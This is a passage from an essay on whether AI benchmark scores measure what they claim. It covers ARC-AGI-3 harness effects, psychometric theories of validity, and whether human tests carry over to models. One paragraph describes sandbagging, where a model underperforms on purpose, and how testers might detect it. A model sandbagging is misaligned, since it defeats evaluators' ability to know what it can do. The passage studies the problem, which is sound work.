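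Jo and Wilson think this matters more for language models than for people. They cite earlier studies in which models changed their answers after small changes in phrasing or format, and note that behaviour also depends on the sampling settings and the earlier conversation. They therefore extend the classical formula so that the observed score is the true score plus separate shifts from the phrasing, settings and context, plus random noise. The shifts are systematic, so repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't cancel them out.

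To separate the true score from the phrasing shift, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the shift averages zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. But nobody has a list of those, and a professional programmer phrases a request differently from a beginner. Averaging over the programmer's phrasings may give a different true score from averaging over the beginner's, with each score correct for its own set of phrasings.

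A shift in scores distorts a comparison between models only if it differs from model to model. If a confusing instruction lowers every model's score by 4 points, the gaps between them stay the same.

### One model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large such differences can be. It consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *Results*, the table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached this score with an adapter suited to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard harness. Adding more games could make both figures more precise but would not remove the difference between them, because they come from different procedures.

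On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
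|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Averaged over the six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scores 44.7% on the standard harness and 98.3% with the adapter. Averaged over all twelve results, it scores 71.5%. Each average is a legitimate true score for some set of conditions, although hardly anybody uses the model in the mixture of conditions behind the last one. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness, but by only about 3 with the adapter.

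The small differences in the table deserve little weight because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than average several. The 99.9% is also the highest of six similar results, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. It is harder to say whether the model really does better with no reasoning than with a little, as the standard column suggests, but repeated runs would settle it.

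A score also depends on which games are used. ARC Prize keeps one set public and another semi-private, which it shows only to the companies whose models it tests. When it checks outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between scores on the two sets as good agreement. It expects some difference because the public games are harder, but 15 points is more than most of the leads that people argue about.

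The harness can also change the ranking. On the standard harness, Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's table, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. The table doesn't name the harness, but its score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.46%, matches Faisal's adapter result for that model. Argon scored only 49.8% on the standard harness. So the adapter apparently adds about 48 points for Argon, 30 for Astra and 17 for Fable. Astra's 2-point lead near the top of the scale, from one run each, may be luck, but Fable's 11-point lead on the standard harness disappears when each model can use its own company's tools.

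Comparing scores within a column can mislead for the same reason. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, released in July, and 99.95% for GPT-6, released in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the July figure comes from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. On the standard harness, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large improvement.

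The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in the other direction, because the 99.9% score came from the model and the harness together. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it contains any knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that similar features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but tripling a score of about 8% still leaves most of the benchmark unsolved. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter, so the adapter did not simply give it more computation.

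### What a model would do if it tried

To decide which of these scores shows what Astra can do, we need to know what a capability is. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to try. They adapted the idea from philosophers' work on human abilities. A sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would succeed if she woke up and tried, but someone who hits one right key by accident cannot.

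This explains why good and bad results don't count equally as evidence. If Astra solves game after game with the adapter, it has the ability to solve them under those conditions. A failure shows that it lacks the ability only if it was trying and the conditions were the ones the claim is about.

A claim that a model does something "reliably" should specify a success rate, and the right rate depends on the use. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in one attempt out of ten. Someone who wants to leave it working overnight would say it can't fix such bugs. But a programmer with a trustworthy automatic check can run ten separate attempts and keep any that pass, which gives a 65% chance of at least one success.

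The word "try" causes more trouble, because people try by intending to do something, and nobody agrees on what would count as intending in a language model. One could say that a model tries to do X whenever somebody asks it to. A model that misunderstands the request then fails at X while trying, and so lacks the ability. Or one could say that it tries only when its work is directed at X, in which case a misunderstanding is no evidence about whether it can do X. These definitions lead to different conclusions about Mowshowitz's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra often misses what the user wants. If trying requires work directed at X, Astra has the abilities that its benchmark scores suggest, and its users are describing a separate failing. If being asked is enough, Astra lacks some of those abilities whenever an ordinary person makes the request.

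The second reading also makes claims of ability hard to refute, since a defender can explain any failure by saying that the model wasn't trying. This is a practical problem because models sometimes underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz lists it among the concerns about Astra. Testers therefore need evidence, other than success, that the model is trying. They can check whether its written reasoning mentions the goal, or whether the score rises when they state the goal more plainly. If several clear requests don't raise the score, it is less plausible that the model could do the task but wasn't trying.

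An old counterexample also applies to accounts of this form. A person in a coma would perhaps raise her arm if she tried, but she can't try, and most people would say she can't raise it. A model trained to refuse every question about dangerous viruses is in a similar position. It can't help a biologist who needs an answer today, but a government worried about misuse should assume it can help, because someone may find a way around the refusals. Harding and Sharadin's definition suits the government's needs better than the biologist's.

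The last difficulty is deciding how much help the tester may give. Giving clear instructions seems fair and giving the answer does not, but worked examples, a notepad, a tool for running code, and extra training on similar tasks fall somewhere in between. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the people it compares the model with had no such tools.

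The adapter is harder to classify because it only gives the model back its own earlier work. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to reason privately before they act and keeps that reasoning in its products, so discarding it creates conditions that customers don't face. ARC Prize answers that a fair comparison between companies requires a shared, minimal interface, and that this interface provides all the information needed to solve each game. Deciding what to write down is then part of the task, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do it.

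OpenAI has the better argument about what its customers will get, and ARC Prize about how well a model can work from its own notes. But a shared interface can still favour some models. If one company trains its models to keep careful notes and another trains its models to rely on stored reasoning, the standard harness rewards the first company's training as well as its models' ability to discover rules. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results, which is more informative than reporting only one.

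### The same answers under four theories

After choosing the test conditions, evaluators also make assumptions when they turn the answers into an estimate of ability. Jo and Wilson tested how much these assumptions matter. They gave eight tasks to seven small open-source models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Four were elementary language exercises, such as picking the word that rhymes, and four were reasoning tasks, such as judging what caused an event or recommending a film. Each question came in several phrasings. They then analysed the answers in four ways.

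Jo and Wilson scored the models by two methods. The first was classical test theory, which is essentially average accuracy. To find the margin of error, they repeatedly drew new samples of questions from the benchmark, keeping all the phrasings of a question together. The second was item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. The methods mostly ranked the models in the same order but gave different gaps between them. On a task that asks whether any of the listed words belongs to a category, a Qwen model came first by both methods, but its lead was much larger under item response theory because it did well on the harder questions. The same model was equally accurate on a task about recognising sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability there because the questions were easier.

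The other two methods estimate separate skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, researchers list the skills that each item requires. In the version that Jo and Wilson used, a language model needs all of an item's skills to solve it, apart from slips and lucky guesses. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A Bayesian network adds links between skills, so weakness in one can help explain weakness in another.

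The two analyses used identical answers but reached different conclusions about the models' social reasoning, because only one included world knowledge as a skill. The models did badly at recommending films, and in the diagnostic model only low scores for social reasoning could account for this. In Jo and Wilson's network, world knowledge affected both the film task and the task about causes, so a lack of it could account for much of the poor performance. The sarcasm task gave better evidence of social reasoning, so the network's estimates of that skill were markedly higher.

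Jo and Wilson present this as a proof of concept, and it covers only small models and simple tasks. Rankings based on plain accuracy mostly stayed the same, so the results don't show that such rankings are generally wrong. They are a reason not to read much into the size of a gap, or into a profile of separate skills, when the evaluators have tried only one set of assumptions. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating the analysis under other plausible theories and reporting where the results differ. They don't claim that any of the four theories is the correct one.

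### What high accuracy could mean

Jo and Wilson accept that quick, rough benchmarks are legitimate for a developer who only wants to know whether today's version of a model beats yesterday's. But they argue that this developer still has to decide which changes in a score are noise, and that other people later quote the same scores as evidence of general progress.

Scores can be very precise if testers fix the procedure first. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), drawing partly on Harding and Sharadin, lists what a tester needs to specify. The tester identifies the system by its name, its version and whether it has had extra training. The tester then describes the background conditions: whether testers reach the model directly or through an assistant product, the settings, the tools, and the limit on computation. The list also includes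 the template that turns each item into a prompt, and who or what grades the answers. A complete specification would also include the pool that the items come from and the number of attempts.

Once testers fix the model version, harness, prompts and pool of items, the remaining error comes mainly from the choice of items and the randomness of the runs. Testers can reduce both as far as their budget allows, so a result of 80% plus or minus 1 point is a realistic aim. That result estimates the model's success rate on items from that pool under those conditions. Other testers can check it by repeating the procedure, as long as the company hasn't changed the model while keeping its name.

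The result is more useful the more closely the procedure matches the intended use. Jo and Wilson give the example of a program that detects a rare disease. Its makers know what it is for, so they can test it on the kind of patients it will be used on and count missed cases and false alarms. A hospital that plans to use one version of a language model, with one fixed prompt, to summarise discharge letters is in nearly the same position, and testing the model on a few thousand of its own letters would give a narrow interval. To measure how good the model is at medicine, the hospital would first have to decide which wards, tasks, prompts and tools to average over, and another hospital could reasonably decide differently.

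## What a score is a score of

A benchmark can give consistent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale shows nearly the same number each time the same person steps on it, and because taller people tend to weigh more, that number gives some idea of the person's height. But it is still a measurement of weight, however many times the person is weighed. Similarly, if the items in a reasoning benchmark test something other than reasoning, adding ten thousand more like them only makes the estimate of that other thing more precise.

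Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

### Leaving something out, letting something in

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means something else affects the scores. Messick thinks every test has both problems to some degree.

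The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, shows how a benchmark can leave something out. It forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark built from these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which gave language models trouble at the time. A model could get every question right and still make mistakes with the larger numbers in a company's accounts.

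Answer format is a common irrelevant influence on scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require a particular format, such as the data notation JSON. Suppose one model solves 90% of the problems but uses the wrong format in a tenth of its correct answers, while another solves 85% and always uses the right format. The first scores 81% and the second 85%, so the model that solves fewer problems ranks higher.

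Irrelevant influences can also make a test too easy. Messick's example is a musician who has to play a piece at sight but has already practised it. A language model has a similar advantage if its training data contained the test items or their answers, which is called contamination. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, so contamination probably raised their GSM8K scores.

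The same influence can be irrelevant to one construct and part of another. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers include it in a broader construct they call mathematical power. Similarly, a test of pure mathematics shouldn't require a model to work out what an ambiguous request means, but a test of how well a model assists people should. Testers therefore have to decide what a benchmark should measure before they can repair it.

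Once benchmark designers have decided what to measure, they can often separate it from other influences on the score. GSM8K's makers wanted to test multi-step reasoning, but a model could reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest building this into the benchmark by having the model answer with an expression such as 3 × 12 + 5, which the scoring software would calculate. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but they are less sure what its scores show about logical reasoning.

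### A place in a network

An employer who hires workers using a block-stacking test can check the scores against how well the workers later do the job. Nobody has a comparable measure for checking a test of anxiety or reasoning. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed validating tests of such attributes by checking whether the scores behave as a theory of the attribute predicts.

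They imagine a test that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, and at 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are. Among four groups with different diagnoses, patients with anxiety have the highest average score. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career plans. One would expect a relationship if the test measured academic ambition, which could also make students sweat over a failed exam.

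Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct with other constructs and with observations. One law might connect anxiety with poor concentration, and another might connect it with sweating. The laws can be statistical, but at least some must involve something observable. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, much as the rules of chess define a bishop by how it moves, whatever the piece looks like.

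As the network grows, psychologists may come to trust a test more than the judgements they first used to check it. They originally valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have accepted the score and looked for something that had held the child back or misled the teachers. SemiAnalysis reasoned similarly when it trusted GDPx over the users who disliked GPT-6.2 Astra. But GDPx was less than a month old, whereas intelligence tests had been studied for about fifty years by 1955.

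The main objection is that psychological networks have too few links to define anything. If we define intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, parents' income might fit the definition too. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, argue that few psychological terms, if any, have a network precise enough to pick out a single attribute. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded that their networks were vague, and that psychologists would know exactly what anxiety is only when they knew all the laws about it. They considered this normal for a young science.

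### A conclusion that someone draws

Messick applies the word "valid" to what people conclude from a score rather than to the test. A GSM8K score may justify concluding that a model can do school mathematics but not that it reasons well in general.

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts it to benchmarks. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, and collect evidence for and against each condition. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

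Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into categories. Researchers can conclude that a program will do about as well on new photographs from the same source if the test photographs played no part in building the program, are a random sample, and are numerous enough. To conclude that it will do well on other collections, they need evidence about how those collections differ. To conclude that the field has made progress on image classification in general, they also have to argue that the benchmark's categories and scoring rule represent that task.

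Messick's version of this account is broader, because it also includes the social consequences of using a test. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, suggest that the American civil rights movement influenced this emphasis. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether they should use it for a given purpose. For example, a test might correctly show that one model knows more about viruses than another. If a government responded with a foolish regulation, the score would still be accurate.

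Messick partly anticipates this objection by separating the harm done by faulty scores from the harm done by accurate ones, which is a problem of social policy. But someone who reads that a test has "high validity" still can't tell whether the evidence is about what the scores mean or about the benefits of using them.

### A cause of the scores

Borsboom and colleagues offer a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the results. Correlation isn't enough, however strong it is. Loud thunder goes with bright lightning because both depend on the electrical discharge and how far away it is. We could use a microphone to predict the lightning's brightness, but it would still be measuring sound.

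In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explain that, in the usual models of differences between people, the causal claim is that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. The claim is not about what happens inside one person, so the definition does not require an inner faculty that produces each answer. For language models, the claim would be that they differ in some respect that deserves the name "reasoning", and that this difference causes some to score higher than others.

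Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Tall people weigh more partly because they are tall, so a bathroom scale would count as a valid measure of height. To exclude such cases, the definition would also have to limit how strongly other attributes, such as how much people eat, can affect the measurement.

A more serious difficulty is finding out whether the attribute exists. Borsboom and colleagues define validity by what is true of the world, not by what testers can show, so a test can be valid before anyone has proved that it is. But two researchers who accept this definition can look at the same scores and disagree about whether any attribute called reasoning produced them.

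### If nothing inside the model answers to the name

Suppose that every language model contains three unrelated mechanisms. One continues number sequences, another checks logical arguments, and a third plans routes. Suppose also that models that are good at one of these tasks tend to be good at the other two, because companies with large budgets improve all three mechanisms at once. Someone averages a model's scores on the three tasks and calls the result a measure of reasoning.

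On the network account, this could be right even if the models contain no single thing called reasoning. Reasoning is defined by its relations to these tasks and to other capabilities, so the scores only have to show those relations. On the causal account, it is wrong. Each test may measure its own skill, but the average is only an index, like a figure for living standards that combines income, schooling and housing. For Messick and Kane, the answer depends on what someone wants to conclude from the scores. The scores may support the conclusion that a model will solve more problems of these three kinds, but concluding that it will do well on an unfamiliar kind of reasoning problem requires separate evidence.

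This disagreement matters if, for example, a company trains its next model intensively on logical arguments. If the mechanisms are separate, the model will improve at logic but not at planning, and anyone who relies on the old correlation will overestimate how well it plans. If all three scores depend on one shared ability and the training improves it, planning should improve too. Researchers could therefore train a model on one task and test it on the others. Improvement on all three would be some evidence for a shared ability, though it could also come from a general habit the model learned in training, such as checking answers.

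Defenders of the network account can accept this experiment. Cronbach and Meehl thought that changing test-takers' circumstances and testing them again was more informative than simply retesting them. A test would be less likely to fit the network by accident if the network included the results of such experiments. The causal account would still require more, because it treats even a complete set of successful predictions as evidence for the attribute, not as what makes the test valid.

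### Reasoning in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) makes the most direct case for applying the network account to language models. Freiesleben, a philosopher, doubts that anyone can yet show that a model has reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inside of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but have not convincingly linked any mechanism to an ability as broad as reasoning.

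Someone who holds the causal account might conclude that we should stop talking about measuring models' capabilities. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. The alternative is to say that a capability is just the behaviour itself. But doing well at one task doesn't cause a model to do well at another, so the causal account would become a description of which behaviours go together, and the network account already provides one.

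Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but give little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network, a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observations.

Freiesleben also answers the objection that networks are too sparse. Psychologists have trouble giving the same people tests of many different constructs, but running another benchmark on the same model is easy, so researchers should find many more links. However, a correlation among this year's models may depend on how companies happen to train them, and a new training method could eliminate it.

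The links also need a theory to start from. Freiesleben proposes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, named after three psychologists and widely regarded as the best supported theory of its kind. It arranges abilities in three levels:

| Level | What it contains, in Freiesleben's version | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top | One general factor | General cognitive ability |
| Middle | Broad capabilities | Reasoning, working memory, processing speed |
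| Bottom | Narrow tasks | Continuing sequences, logical arguments, multi-step planning |

People who score high on one broad capability tend to score high on the others, which the theory explains with a general factor. Reasoning is therefore defined by the tasks grouped under it and by its relations to the other broad capabilities, not by any single task.

Freiesleben's approach begins with a separate benchmark for each narrow task. For the task of completing sequences, one item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the only accepted answer. The items should represent the whole task, so they might also include sequences of words, such as Monday, Wednesday, Friday. If another team independently writes a benchmark for the same task, the two sets of scores should correlate strongly.

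The tester then uses a weighted average of the task scores as the score for reasoning and compares it with scores for other capabilities. Models that reason well should also have good working memory, as people who reason well do. Psychologists call such a relationship convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is the absence of a relationship where the theory predicts none. Freiesleben's example is emotional intelligence, which should be independent of reasoning.

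Koh, in *Current LLM Evaluations Do Not Sufficiently Measure All We Need*, discusses a puzzle that models in 2024 often got wrong. If Alice has some number of brothers and some number of sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. Leading models scored at least 85% on two popular benchmarks, but the best of them, GPT-4o, solved only 65% of these puzzles. Koh takes this as a sign that the benchmarks lack convergent evidence. But convergent evidence depends on correlations across many models, not just on whether scores are high or low, and the benchmarks and the puzzle partly agreed on how the models ranked. The models that did best on the benchmarks were also the only ones to solve about 40% or more of the puzzles. The gap in scores is better evidence that the benchmarks left out something the puzzle tests.

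Now suppose that, across 60 models, reasoning correlates at 0.8 with working memory and at 0.7 with emotional intelligence. The 0.8 fits the theory, but the 0.7 doesn't. Perhaps the test of emotional intelligence uses long stories that only a good reasoner can follow. Or perhaps the test is fine and the theory is wrong about language models, because more training improves both capabilities. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right, just as a poor fit to the Rasch model doesn't show which of its assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

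Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because few benchmarks have been carefully validated. This is sensible for a new test, but it carries a risk that Michell saw in psychometrics. If testers keep revising their benchmarks until the scores match the human theory, the match is no longer evidence for the theory. They can reduce this risk by finalizing the revised benchmark before trying it on models they have not used before. But if models' scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together, even well-made tests may fail to show that reasoning is a distinct ability.

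Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can be very good at reasoning while having very poor working memory, which would be surprising under the human theory. But a model's memory depends partly on its harness, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. The human theory has nothing like software that controls what a test-taker can remember, so testers have to specify the harness before they can use the network to predict anything about memory.

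Freiesleben expects that a network for language models may eventually differ from the human one. The reason to start with the human theory is that people will understand "reasoning" as they do when they talk about each other, and will assume that a model which reasons well also has the related abilities. That is a good reason to check whether models have those abilities. But if they don't, redefining "reasoning" to fit the models would bring back the misunderstanding that the human theory was meant to prevent, so it would be clearer to use another word.

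### What benchmark makers report

Most benchmark makers have done much less than Freiesleben asks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, used a language model to discard unsuitable papers, and had 29 experts review the rest. This left 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

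| What the paper included | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar constructs | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The definitions are weaker than the first row suggests. The reviewers judged 47.8% of them to be contested, meaning that the construct, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all the papers, including those without a definition, only about 41% had a widely agreed one.

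The choice of items was often weak too. About one paper in eight took all its items from datasets that happened to be available, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review has a reliability problem too. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer for about 76% of the papers. Reviewers can easily disagree about whether a definition is contested or whether an argument counts as evidence of validity. The percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, though errors of this size could hardly turn 16% into a majority.

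The papers date from 2018 to 2024, mostly from the later years. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they missed benchmarks companies released without peer review. Their figures describe the research papers of that period and don't show whether newer company benchmarks such as GDPx are better or worse.

### Faults of practice and faults of principle

Many of these faults have known remedies. Benchmark makers can estimate uncertainty, choose items more carefully, test formatting separately from problem-solving, and publish evidence for what they say their scores mean, but they often don't. Psychologists have a similar record. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the advice Cronbach and Meehl gave in 1955, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

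Contested definitions are harder because people may disagree about what they want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks on others, while the other includes hidden hostility. The same evidence could convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. Likewise, one researcher may count adapting a memorised proof as reasoning and another may not. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers also state what their construct excludes. If both researchers did this, each could build a good test of their own construct. One model might then be better at reasoning in the first sense and another in the second, and no further testing would show which sense is correct.

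Better practice also can't guarantee that a construct corresponds to a single attribute. If training models on logical arguments repeatedly failed to improve their planning, and training them on planning failed to improve their logic, that would be evidence that the two skills are separate. The average of the two scores would then not measure one ability, even with larger samples and an agreed definition, though the average might still help someone choose a model for work that needs both skills.

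## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a model

In one international study of school mathematics, the translators in one country simplified the wording of the questions by about a grade level so that reading difficulty would not affect the results. Hambleton (2002) explains in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments* that this made the questions easier there, so that country's scores could no longer be meaningfully compared with other countries'. On a wordy question, a pupil given the simpler wording would have a better chance than a pupil who was equally good at mathematics but had the harder wording.

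Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Test-takers of equal ability from different groups have systematically different chances of solving an item. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in both groups. Formally, for every level of ability and every group:

P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability)

Once we know someone's ability, learning their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. One group can still score higher on average, because its members may have more of the ability.

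To look for such items, researchers have to compare people of equal ability, usually by matching them on total score. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) used this method on a physics test and found eight items with large differences between men and women, two of them in women's favour. But the method relies on the total score being fair. If simpler wording had made every mathematics question easier to the same degree, pupils with equal totals would have done equally well on each question, and the analysis would have found nothing.

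### What passing the bar exam implies

American law graduates usually have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. The exam doesn't test whether they would invent a court case and cite it to a judge, because people who know that much law rarely do. Someone who treats a language model's pass as evidence of legal skill is reasoning like this:

1. People who pass the bar exam usually have other abilities that legal work requires and the exam doesn't test.
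2. This model passed the bar exam.
3. Passing goes together with those other abilities in models as it does in people.
4. So this model probably has those other abilities.

The argument fails at premise 3. The premise may be true of some abilities, but neither the record of human lawyers nor the model's exam result is evidence for it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which argues for developing separate tests for AI, mentions three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The incident shows a kind of failure that passing the exam makes unlikely in a person but may not make unlikely in a model. It doesn't show how often models invent cases, or that the program involved could have passed the exam.

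Measurement invariance would not be enough to establish premise 3. Even if the exam measured legal knowledge equally well in people and models, that knowledge might go together with careful citation only in people. Testers would have to give a range of models both the exam and real legal work, and see whether the exam scores predicted the quality of the work.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative. It is easier to give agreeable answers to a questionnaire than correct answers to an exam, so tests of ability may carry over better from people to models.

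Similar scores from models and people don't show that a test measures the same thing in both. Personality questionnaires often pair opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", which people rate from 1 to 5. The scorer reverses the second rating, so 4 becomes 2. A model that answers 4 to everything therefore averages 3, close to the human averages of 2.89 to 3.66 that Sühr and colleagues quote from one sample. Psychologists routinely check for invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in different groups, before they use it with a new human population. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* pointed this out in 2023, when researchers were starting to give these questionnaires to models.

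Designers of human tests also assume that test-takers have some basic skills. Fauss gives the example of a critical-thinking test that allows for differences in literacy but not in the ability to count or tell north from south. A language model is highly literate but may lack these basic skills.

### Students and chatbots on one chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) looked for items that work differently in people and models. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 school students had taken, and the 40-item mathematical part of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each test 20 times. For each item, Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test.

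Their main method flagged ten items on each test. As a check, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The check produced no false alarms on the entrance exam and a few on the chemistry test, mostly on items that were poor at separating strong students from weak ones.

Some of the differences in chemistry were large:

| What the item requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
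|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a diagram that leaves out the water molecules | 92% | 48% |
| Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gases | 78% | 37% |
| Applying conservation of mass to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |

How chatbots rank against students therefore depends on how many diagrams the test contains. The diagram items are still fair, since chemists have to read diagrams. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the items may measure several skills that develop together in students but separately in chatbots.

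The sample of chatbots is also small. The 120 sets of answers come from only six models, each run twenty times, and twenty runs of one model are more like one student retaking the test than like twenty different students. Three of the six were older models that scored much lower than the newer ones. The results are good evidence about these six chatbots but provide little evidence about models in general.

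### Defining general intelligence by human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, based a whole measure on human testing. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, adapted tasks from human tests for each, and gave every ability a tenth of the total score:

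| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

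A task for storing memories might ask a model to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", can hide weaknesses at such tasks. For example, a model that can't store anything new can reread a project's entire code each time it needs it. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only these two models, so the 57% is not a guide to current ones.

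*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores, because in people a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs the rest. It instead uses a range of averages that penalise low scores more heavily. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. Across the whole range, GPT-5 gets about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded part of this. They say a model that scored 90% in total with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

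*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for its well-developed tests and precise comparison group, but notes that it doesn't specify whether performing a task when prompted is enough.

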